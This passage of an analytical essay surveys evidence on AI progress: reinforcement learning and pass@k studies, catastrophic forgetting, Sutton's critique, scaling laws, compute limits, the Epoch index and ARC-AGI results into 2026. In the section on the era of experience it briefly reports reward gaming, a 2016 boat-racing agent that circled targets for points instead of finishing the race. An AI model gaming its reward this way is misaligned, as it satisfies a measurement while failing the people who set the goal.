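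Chollet argues that enough training can produce skill at one task without general ability, so success on a published puzzle can also mislead. To show that reasoning has become more general, researchers would have to test new models on types of puzzle that did not exist when they were trained.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Much of the improvement in AI models' reasoning since 2024 came from reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. Sceptics suspect that RL only brings out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. If so, RL could not take a model far beyond its pretraining data.

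Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{128} \approx 99.9\%$$

Suppose that after RL, the model always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 and pass@128 are both 60%. It has become much more useful, but it can no longer solve those four problems.

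Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better than pretrained models on the first attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, but the pretrained models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, RL training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26% to 43% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

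A pretrained model might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. The pretrained models also assigned high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues. It examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the pre-RL model solved all 29. Short training mainly taught a model to put its answers in the required format, but a further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy, with formatting set aside, from 30% to 41%.

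Other experiments gave conflicting results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that RL raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points, even though Yue and colleagues used models from the same project. Both results can be right, because a lead at a small $k$ can disappear at a larger one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the sceptical view. On a family of programming puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters scored zero at pass@128, but after RL in stages it solved all 100 test puzzles. If a model fails 128 times on each of 100 puzzles, its average chance of success is probably below 1 in 4,000, so RL did much more here than increase the frequency of solutions the model already found fairly often.

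The answer may depend on the stage of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a trillion-parameter model. At first pass@1024 rose, so the model was solving problems it had failed to solve in a thousand attempts. Then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising.

Even if RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it can produce a new ability on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it completes the task about once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the task about 35% of the time. Nobody could have found that ability by sampling from the pretrained model, although the model could sometimes do each step.

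Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its own pretrained version at every $k$. The network could therefore represent better reasoning than RL had produced. They attribute this gap to poor exploration and suggest longer training and more interaction with an environment, which would extend the current approach.

A related worry is that RL works best where a program can check the answer. Belova, Kansal and colleagues argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) that LLMs reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have exact concepts and rules. For other fields, they propose writing down the concepts explicitly, for example as a network of linked medical facts, and using them to generate training problems for small specialised models. Their proposal would replace the single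 giant model but keep language models, so much of the current approach would survive even if they are right.

### Why a model's weights stay fixed after training

RL changes a model only during training, whereas a person in a new job learns every day. One reason developers keep the weights fixed after training is catastrophic forgetting, which the experiments with sleep phases tried to reduce. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one.

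This happens because a network stores everything in the same weights. Suppose that training on task A ends with weights $w_i^*$, which make the error on A as small as possible. If training on task B then moves the weights to $w_i$, the error on A rises by roughly

$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

where $F_i$ is how sensitive task A is to weight $i$. Ordinary training on B ignores $F_i$, so it may change the very weights that A depends on. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind added a similar sum to the error that training minimises, so that important weights became harder to move. This reduced forgetting, but the more old tasks a network protects, the less freedom it has to learn new ones.

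Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. With some common settings, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few little-used neurons at regular intervals largely prevented the decline.

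Developers would have reasons to keep weights fixed even if forgetting were solved. One set of weights usually serves millions of people, so anything a model learned from one user could reach another. Users could also teach it harmful behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after Twitter users got it to post racist messages. A model that changed every day would also soon differ from the one its developers had tested for safety.

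### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks that LLMs' failure to learn from experience is a fundamental fault. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that LLMs learn to imitate people and can predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen when it acts. He also said that LLMs have no real goal, because predicting the next token does not change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is better than another, so a system has no standard for learning from its experience. When something unexpected happens during use, an LLM's weights do not change. Sutton therefore doubts that LLMs are a good starting point, which brings him close to the replacement claim.

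RL on checkable tasks partly answers Sutton's objection, because a model in training does have a goal, such as making a program pass its tests. When Patel mentioned success in mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the world behaves. The distinction is fair, but it applies less well to a model that runs its program and gets an unexpected error. Sutton's point about learning during use is stronger, because RL normally ends before the model is released.

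In April 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, set out an alternative in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future systems to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, and to act through software and machines as well as by talking to people. The reward would come from measurements of the world instead of people's opinions of the systems' answers. For a user who wants to get fitter, the measurements might include resting heart rate and hours of sleep. The systems would also plan by predicting the results of their actions, and might find ways of reasoning that no person uses.

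The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. But AlphaProof was built on a pretrained language model, so the example supports extending the current approach at least as much as replacing it. Systems rewarded according to a measurement are also known to sometimes raise the measurement without doing what people want. In an OpenAI experiment in 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

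### Context, notes and retraining

The simplest way to teach a model something without changing its weights is to put the information in its context. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that Gemini could then translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of the book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. Models were therefore learning from the context, but more by analogy than by applying stated rules.

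A model loses what it learns this way when the context ends, unless it writes notes for later use. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep a running file of useful methods. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it found that a short program could do the search, recorded this in its file, and reused it. This is lasting learning in a practical sense, and it avoids catastrophic forgetting because the weights stay the same.

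Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom tries once and then leaves written advice for the next. No amount of advice would enable a beginner to play well. A model that has read a long-serving colleague's notes might be in a similar position.

Developers can also retrain a model on data from its use. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, said in September 2025 that it retrained its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. This fits Sutton's description of learning from consequences well. However, the reward came from a narrow task with hundreds of millions of requests a day, while a new employee has to learn from a handful of cases.

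### Networks designed to keep learning

Some researchers have reduced forgetting by limiting which weights can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave a small language model a large table of memory slots. They then trained it on new facts, changing only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. It learned the facts as well as it did when training could change all the weights, but its score on an older set of questions fell by 11% instead of 89%. The test covered isolated facts, which are probably easier to keep apart than skills.

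RL also seems to cause less forgetting than training on examples. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that when both methods taught a model a new task equally well, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. RL learns from the model's own attempts, so it tends to find solutions close to what the model already does. This may be the same tendency that Yue and colleagues saw as a limit. If so, methods that explore more widely may also cause more forgetting.

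*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes a more thorough redesign. A transformer has no memory between its context, which affects the very next token, and its weights, which never change after training. The paper treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Its design, Hope, has several blocks of memory. One might update after every few hundred tokens and another after many thousands, so that new information can change the fast blocks without immediately overwriting what the slow ones hold. The paper reports that additional levels of memory improved the model's use of long texts, and it describes how to convert an existing pretrained model into one that keeps learning. The experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. *VisionHOPE* (2026) has since adapted the design for images.

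Unlike most of the puzzle failures, the lack of lasting learning has persisted through several generations of models. *A Definition of AGI* found it missing from both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Vinyals still listed it as missing in May 2026. Its absence is therefore better evidence for the insufficiency claim than failure on any single puzzle. But developers have spent much less effort on it than on reasoning, partly because they have other reasons to keep weights fixed, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

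To measure how much weight updates after training matter, researchers could give two copies of a model the same unfamiliar job for several months. Both copies would keep notes, but only one would also update its weights. If they improved equally, notes would be enough for that kind of work. If the copy that updated its weights improved more without losing its older abilities, developers would have found a useful form of learning that today's systems lack.

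## Measured returns to more computing power and data

The plateau claim is that current methods will soon stop improving, no matter how much anyone spends on them. Researchers have measured the returns to more computing power and data since about 2020, and for pretraining these returns are unusually regular.

### The scaling law for pretraining

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the models' final errors:

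$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average error per token, $-\log p$, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the error caused by the model's limited size, and the third is the error caused by limited training. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how large these two errors are and how fast they shrink. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

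Only the last two terms can shrink, so their sum is called the reducible error. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it is

$$\frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 0.25$$

With ten times as many parameters (N) and tokens (D), the two terms fall to about 0.038 and 0.086, and their sum, the reducible error, falls to 0.12. Training requires roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so halving the reducible error takes 100 times as much computing power.

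Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their results that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. They used the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. A scaling law from 2020 had implied that developers should put most of any extra computing power into making models larger. This was wrong, even though error had also fallen smoothly in the experiments behind that law.

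The 2022 constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The table compares the two fits.

| Parameters | Tokens | Computing power | Reducible error (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Reducible error (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
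| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.062 | 0.030 |

In both fits, the reducible error falls by about half or slightly more at each step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supported the main advice to increase parameters and tokens together. But the corrected value of $E$ is 1.82 instead of 1.69, a difference about as large as the entire reduction in loss from the first hundredfold increase under the original fit. The law therefore predicts the next step more reliably than the limit that loss approaches.

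### Diminishing returns and steady progress

People who agree on this curve still draw opposite conclusions from it. Under the original fit, returns diminish steeply. The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the error by 0.123, and the second, which takes 100 times as much computing power, lowers it by only 0.062. But each increase also removes the same share of the remaining reducible error, so if computing power grows by a constant factor every year, that error halves at regular intervals. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Toby Ord accepts that the gains are steady but stresses that they depend on exponential growth in inputs, which can't continue forever. He also suspects that this growth has hidden basic weaknesses in how the models learn.

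The law does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given error. In the worked example, total error falls from 1.94 to 1.81, so the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. Even a small drop in error can accompany a substantial gain in ability. The formula puts Chinchilla's error only about 3% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge.

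Small gains in accuracy at each step can make a model much more likely to complete a long task. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparently sudden new abilities came from all-or-nothing scoring of such tasks. But a model might also lower its error by learning the names of minor footballers, which would help with few other tasks. A smoothly falling error curve therefore can't show that AGI is coming, and a flattening one wouldn't prove that useful abilities had stopped improving.

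### The apparent slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

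OpenAI released Orion, its largest model up to then, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests of science and mathematics, but o3-mini, a much smaller model trained to reason at length, scored higher still in both subjects. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment, but it isn't clear that the scaling law had failed. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said GPT-4.5's pretraining used about ten times the computing power of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2022 formula, a tenfold increase cuts the reducible error by about 30%, while a 70-fold increase cuts it by nearly half. The law therefore predicted a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3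 to GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check whether GPT-4.5's error matched the prediction.

At a conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. A year later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the "age of research". He said scaling had attracted companies as a low-risk investment, since they could be fairly sure of getting a better model. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything. This view is compatible with the scaling law and is closer to the insufficiency claim than to the plateau claim, since he wasn't predicting that improvement would stop.

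According to R&D World, Gary Marcus argues that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, and that they have already begun to fail. His examples are two 2025 models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. He is right that no theory guarantees the laws, and Sarma and colleagues likewise call them an empirical regularity, though one with some predictive value. But GPT-5 is a poor test of the effect of more pretraining, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5. Llama 4's disappointing performance could reflect mistakes at Meta rather than a failure of the scaling laws.

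Developers did change how they spent the money. Ord says in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining stalled and that reinforcement learning took over from late 2024. The stall may have been temporary. R&D World reports that by spring 2026 OpenAI had finished a new pretraining run, code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that better pretraining makes the later stages easier because the model starts more capable and makes fewer mistakes while it practises. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible.

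### Returns to reinforcement learning

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's score on a mathematics competition. Each time OpenAI multiplied the computing power by a given factor, the score rose by roughly the same number of points, whether the extra power was used for reinforcement learning or for letting the model reason longer. A score can't exceed 100%, so this trend has to level off eventually, and later researchers tried to find out where.

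The largest public experiment is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained mostly on mathematics problems and measured how often a model solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

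$R(C)$ is the success rate after RL with computing power $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $k$ were 1, using ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ would produce 91% of the possible gain, and the next tenfold increase would add another 8% of the possible gain.

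Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 processor hours, and correctly predicted the second half. Their best method, on a model with 8 billion parameters, had a ceiling of about 61% success. If no amount of extra reinforcement learning could raise the success rate above that ceiling, this would be a true plateau.

But the ceiling was specific to one model, method and set of problems. Making the calculations in the network's last layer more precise raised it from 52% to 61% in one version of the method. Letting the model write longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model's final result with a sixth as much RL computing power. The curve therefore describes what happens when a developer increases one input and holds the others fixed, which developers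 of leading models rarely do for long.

A ceiling is also hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. An S-shaped curve and a line that rises by the same amount for every doubling of computing power fitted the results almost equally well. The researchers then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the total computing power. The version trained on mathematics alone stayed close to the line, while the version trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. Meta reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, but the results from Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that such a line is weak evidence about the effect of the next tenfold increase in computing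 power.

Ord objects that further gains from RL would take far more computing power. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from 100 times more computing power while the model answers would take about 10,000 times more RL. RL could grow quickly at first because developers had used so little of it. Khatri and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose RL used 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining. Ten times more RL would still use only 37.5% as much as pretraining, but 10,000 times more would use 375 times as much. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they use the model.

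The estimate depends on a few published charts, mostly about one mathematics competition. It also can't hold for every model, because it implies that giving a merely pretrained model 100 times as many tokens should make it as good as one with 10,000 times as much RL. A model that hasn't learned to reason at length would benefit little from most of the extra tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on RL thin and adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. If it falls tenfold each year, reasoning that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two years. Ord's burden would then be temporary for any particular ability, though the newest abilities would still be expensive at first.

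### The Epoch Capabilities Index

None of these curves measures the ability of leading models as a whole. Developers no longer publish pretraining error for most of them, and individual tests become useless as scores near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on test $b$ follows

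$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(c_m - d_b)}}$$

where $c_m$ is the model's ability, $d_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch fits all the abilities and difficulties together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests. Hard new tests can thus extend the scale when old ones fill up, a method that Genewein and colleagues consider a sound basis for extrapolation.

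Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. No score corresponds to AGI. The table lists four models that had or tied for the highest score when they were released.

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, that the best score on the index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. In a September 2026 update, the rate since September 2024 was 14 points a year. Scores rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

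The best models were improving faster in the period when newspapers reported a slowdown. The reports may have been accurate about pretraining, but reasoning models appeared at about the same time and seem to have more than made up for any slowdown there. The index is the more relevant measure for the plateau claim because that claim covers the whole approach.

A sceptic can object that many of the index's tests are in mathematics, programming and science and have checkable answers, which is where reinforcement learning works best. If progress has sped up in these areas and slowed elsewhere, the index would mostly show the speed-up. It also gives little weight to abilities such as lasting learning, so no increase in the index can refute the insufficiency claim.

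The index also doesn't measure the inputs behind the gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, computer hardware has become about 1.5 times better per dollar each year, investment in it has grown 2.5 times a year, and better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If that rate still holds, the index now rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The scaling law shows the same pattern of steady gains from multiplying inputs.

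### Text, synthetic data and repetition

Human text is the input most likely to run short. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That stock is roughly ten times the 20 to 30 trillion tokens that a large model trains on now, and they expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Training on ten times more text would allow about 100 times more computing power, because the number of parameters should grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

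Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through the data were almost as useful as fresh text, and that further passes soon stopped helping. Images and video add more data, although nobody knows how much an hour of video helps a model that mainly works with words.

Another option is synthetic data, meaning text that models write. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and the models got steadily worse as rare words and ideas disappeared, a decline now known as model collapse. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline largely stops if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it, which is closer to actual practice.

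Synthetic data can even make a model better than its teacher at some tasks. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, largely on text generated by other models, including GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science but did far worse at recalling obscure facts. Models can generate unlimited exercises and worked solutions, but facts about the world have to come from other sources. Genewein and colleagues think data from models' own actions, in simulations and in the world, could overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. That seems most likely in fields where a program can check the results.

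### Electricity, chips and money

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be possible by 2030. They expected electricity to be the tightest limit, allowing about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations. Chip production would allow about $9 \times 10^{29}$, and data, including images and video, about $2 \times 10^{30}$. The electricity limit is 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest runs would reach about that size by 2030 if their computing power kept growing fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues say it has for the past decade.

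The scaling law gives an idea of what such a run would need. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter,

$$6 \times N \times 20N = 2 \times 10^{29} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx 4 \times 10^{13}, \quad D \approx 8 \times 10^{14}$$

This is 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. The token count is well above Villalobos's central estimate of the stock of text, but developers could reach that number by using the stock three times. In practice they would probably spend much of the computing power on reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems and ways to check answers than on text.

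The run would also need several gigawatts of electricity, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Developers would have about four years to build a much larger site or divide the run among several.

Money may be the first limit on further scaling. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, around a fifth of current US GDP. Investors would accept that only if AI earned enormous sums. Spending growth will probably have to slow well before 2030, even if every scaling law holds.

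Slower spending would not stop progress, because chips and methods would still improve. If investment stopped growing but those two trends continued, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. If the index still gained the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, it would rise by about 9 points a year, close to its pace before 2024. This estimate may be optimistic, since researchers need computing power to find better methods.

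### How a plateau would show up in the data

If pretraining hit a plateau, larger models' error would stay clearly above the fitted curve, even with enough good data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, still describes error as falling smoothly and predictably with scale. But outsiders can't check this for the leading models, so a company could know about a break in the curve for some time before anyone else did.

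Performance in individual reinforcement learning runs already levels off. The whole approach would plateau if larger models, longer reasoning and new kinds of problems no longer raised that ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning do raise it, though they tested models much smaller than the leading ones.

If current research were approaching a dead end, the best score on the Epoch index would stay nearly flat for a year or more while several developers kept increasing their effective compute and the hardest tests still had room for improvement. A few months without a higher score would mean little, since leading models come out at irregular intervals. The index shows no such flattening up to September 2026.

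A slowdown caused by limited funding would look similar to a real plateau on a chart of scores against time. The two would look different on a chart of scores against effective compute, because each tenfold increase in effective compute would still raise scores by about as much as before in a funding slowdown, but by less in a real plateau.

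## Benchmark results from 2019 to 2026

The Epoch index is only as informative as the tests it combines. A higher score may come from greater general ability or from training on the kinds of questions in those tests. Chollet's ARC puzzles help distinguish the two, because he designed them so that memorised skill would help as little as possible.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

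A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has 3 × 3 cells and the second has 9 × 9. Wherever the small grid has a coloured cell, the matching block of the large grid contains a copy of the whole small grid, and the other blocks are black. The solver has to work out the rule, then use it to fill in the large grid for a new small grid, with every cell correct. Every puzzle has a different rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives other examples, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest shape.

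ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that combine several rules or have a rule that depends on context. These are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of colours and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for the level is

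$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person therefore scores 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the organisers planned to stop an AI after about five times the human number of attempts. Under that limit, a finished level would score about 4% or more, so the scores below 1% at launch suggest the models finished almost no levels. An AI that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human baseline would score only 63%.

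The table's scores for commercial models come from a "semi-private" set of tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, does not publish these tasks but has to send them to the companies' servers. Competition entries ran offline on a fully private set. The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning team confirms its own score in a press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

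| Test | Date | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Average person (on a published set) | about 64% |
| | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | 21% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 76% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Average person | about 60% |
| | March 2025 | Leading models | under 5% |
| | Late 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
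| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| | December 2026 | Competition winner, Fields Model | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Human baseline | 100% |
| | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

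OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also has a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses older material when the conversation gets long.

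The 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other companies' models, which play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness. The harness affected Astra's score more than how long it reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter.

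OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With retained reasoning and condensed context, Sol scored 38.3%. This score probably comes from the published games, which are easier to prepare for, because a tripling fits Sol's 13.3% on those games better than the 7.8% often used for comparison. Chollet accepted part of the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the test but allows general settings that every customer can use, if the testers report the settings and the cost.

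By that standard, the 99.9% is a fair description of what Astra can do in these games when people use it as OpenAI intended, but it can't be compared with other models' Standard scores. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapter in November and 70.3% without it, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Harnesses that people write for particular games can fail on others. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report a much more general harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens in the game. But they measured it themselves on the published games, reran the games with low scores on a stronger model, and kept the better result.

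### How the models improved at the games

An ARC Prize analysis of 160 games from spring 2026, covered in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, describes errors by the earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to aim the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

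Only months later, Astra invented a compact notation for each game. It recorded where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves it planned, then acted on these notes. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

The comparison with people depends on the baseline, which here is the median among players who finished the level. The baseline at the launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to beat. Astra also cost far more than the human players. At most 110 of the games are unpublished, so its $18,817 run cost at least $171 a game, while ARC Prize paid participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes account of everything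 a system already knows, so needing few actions in a new game is only part of what he wants to measure.

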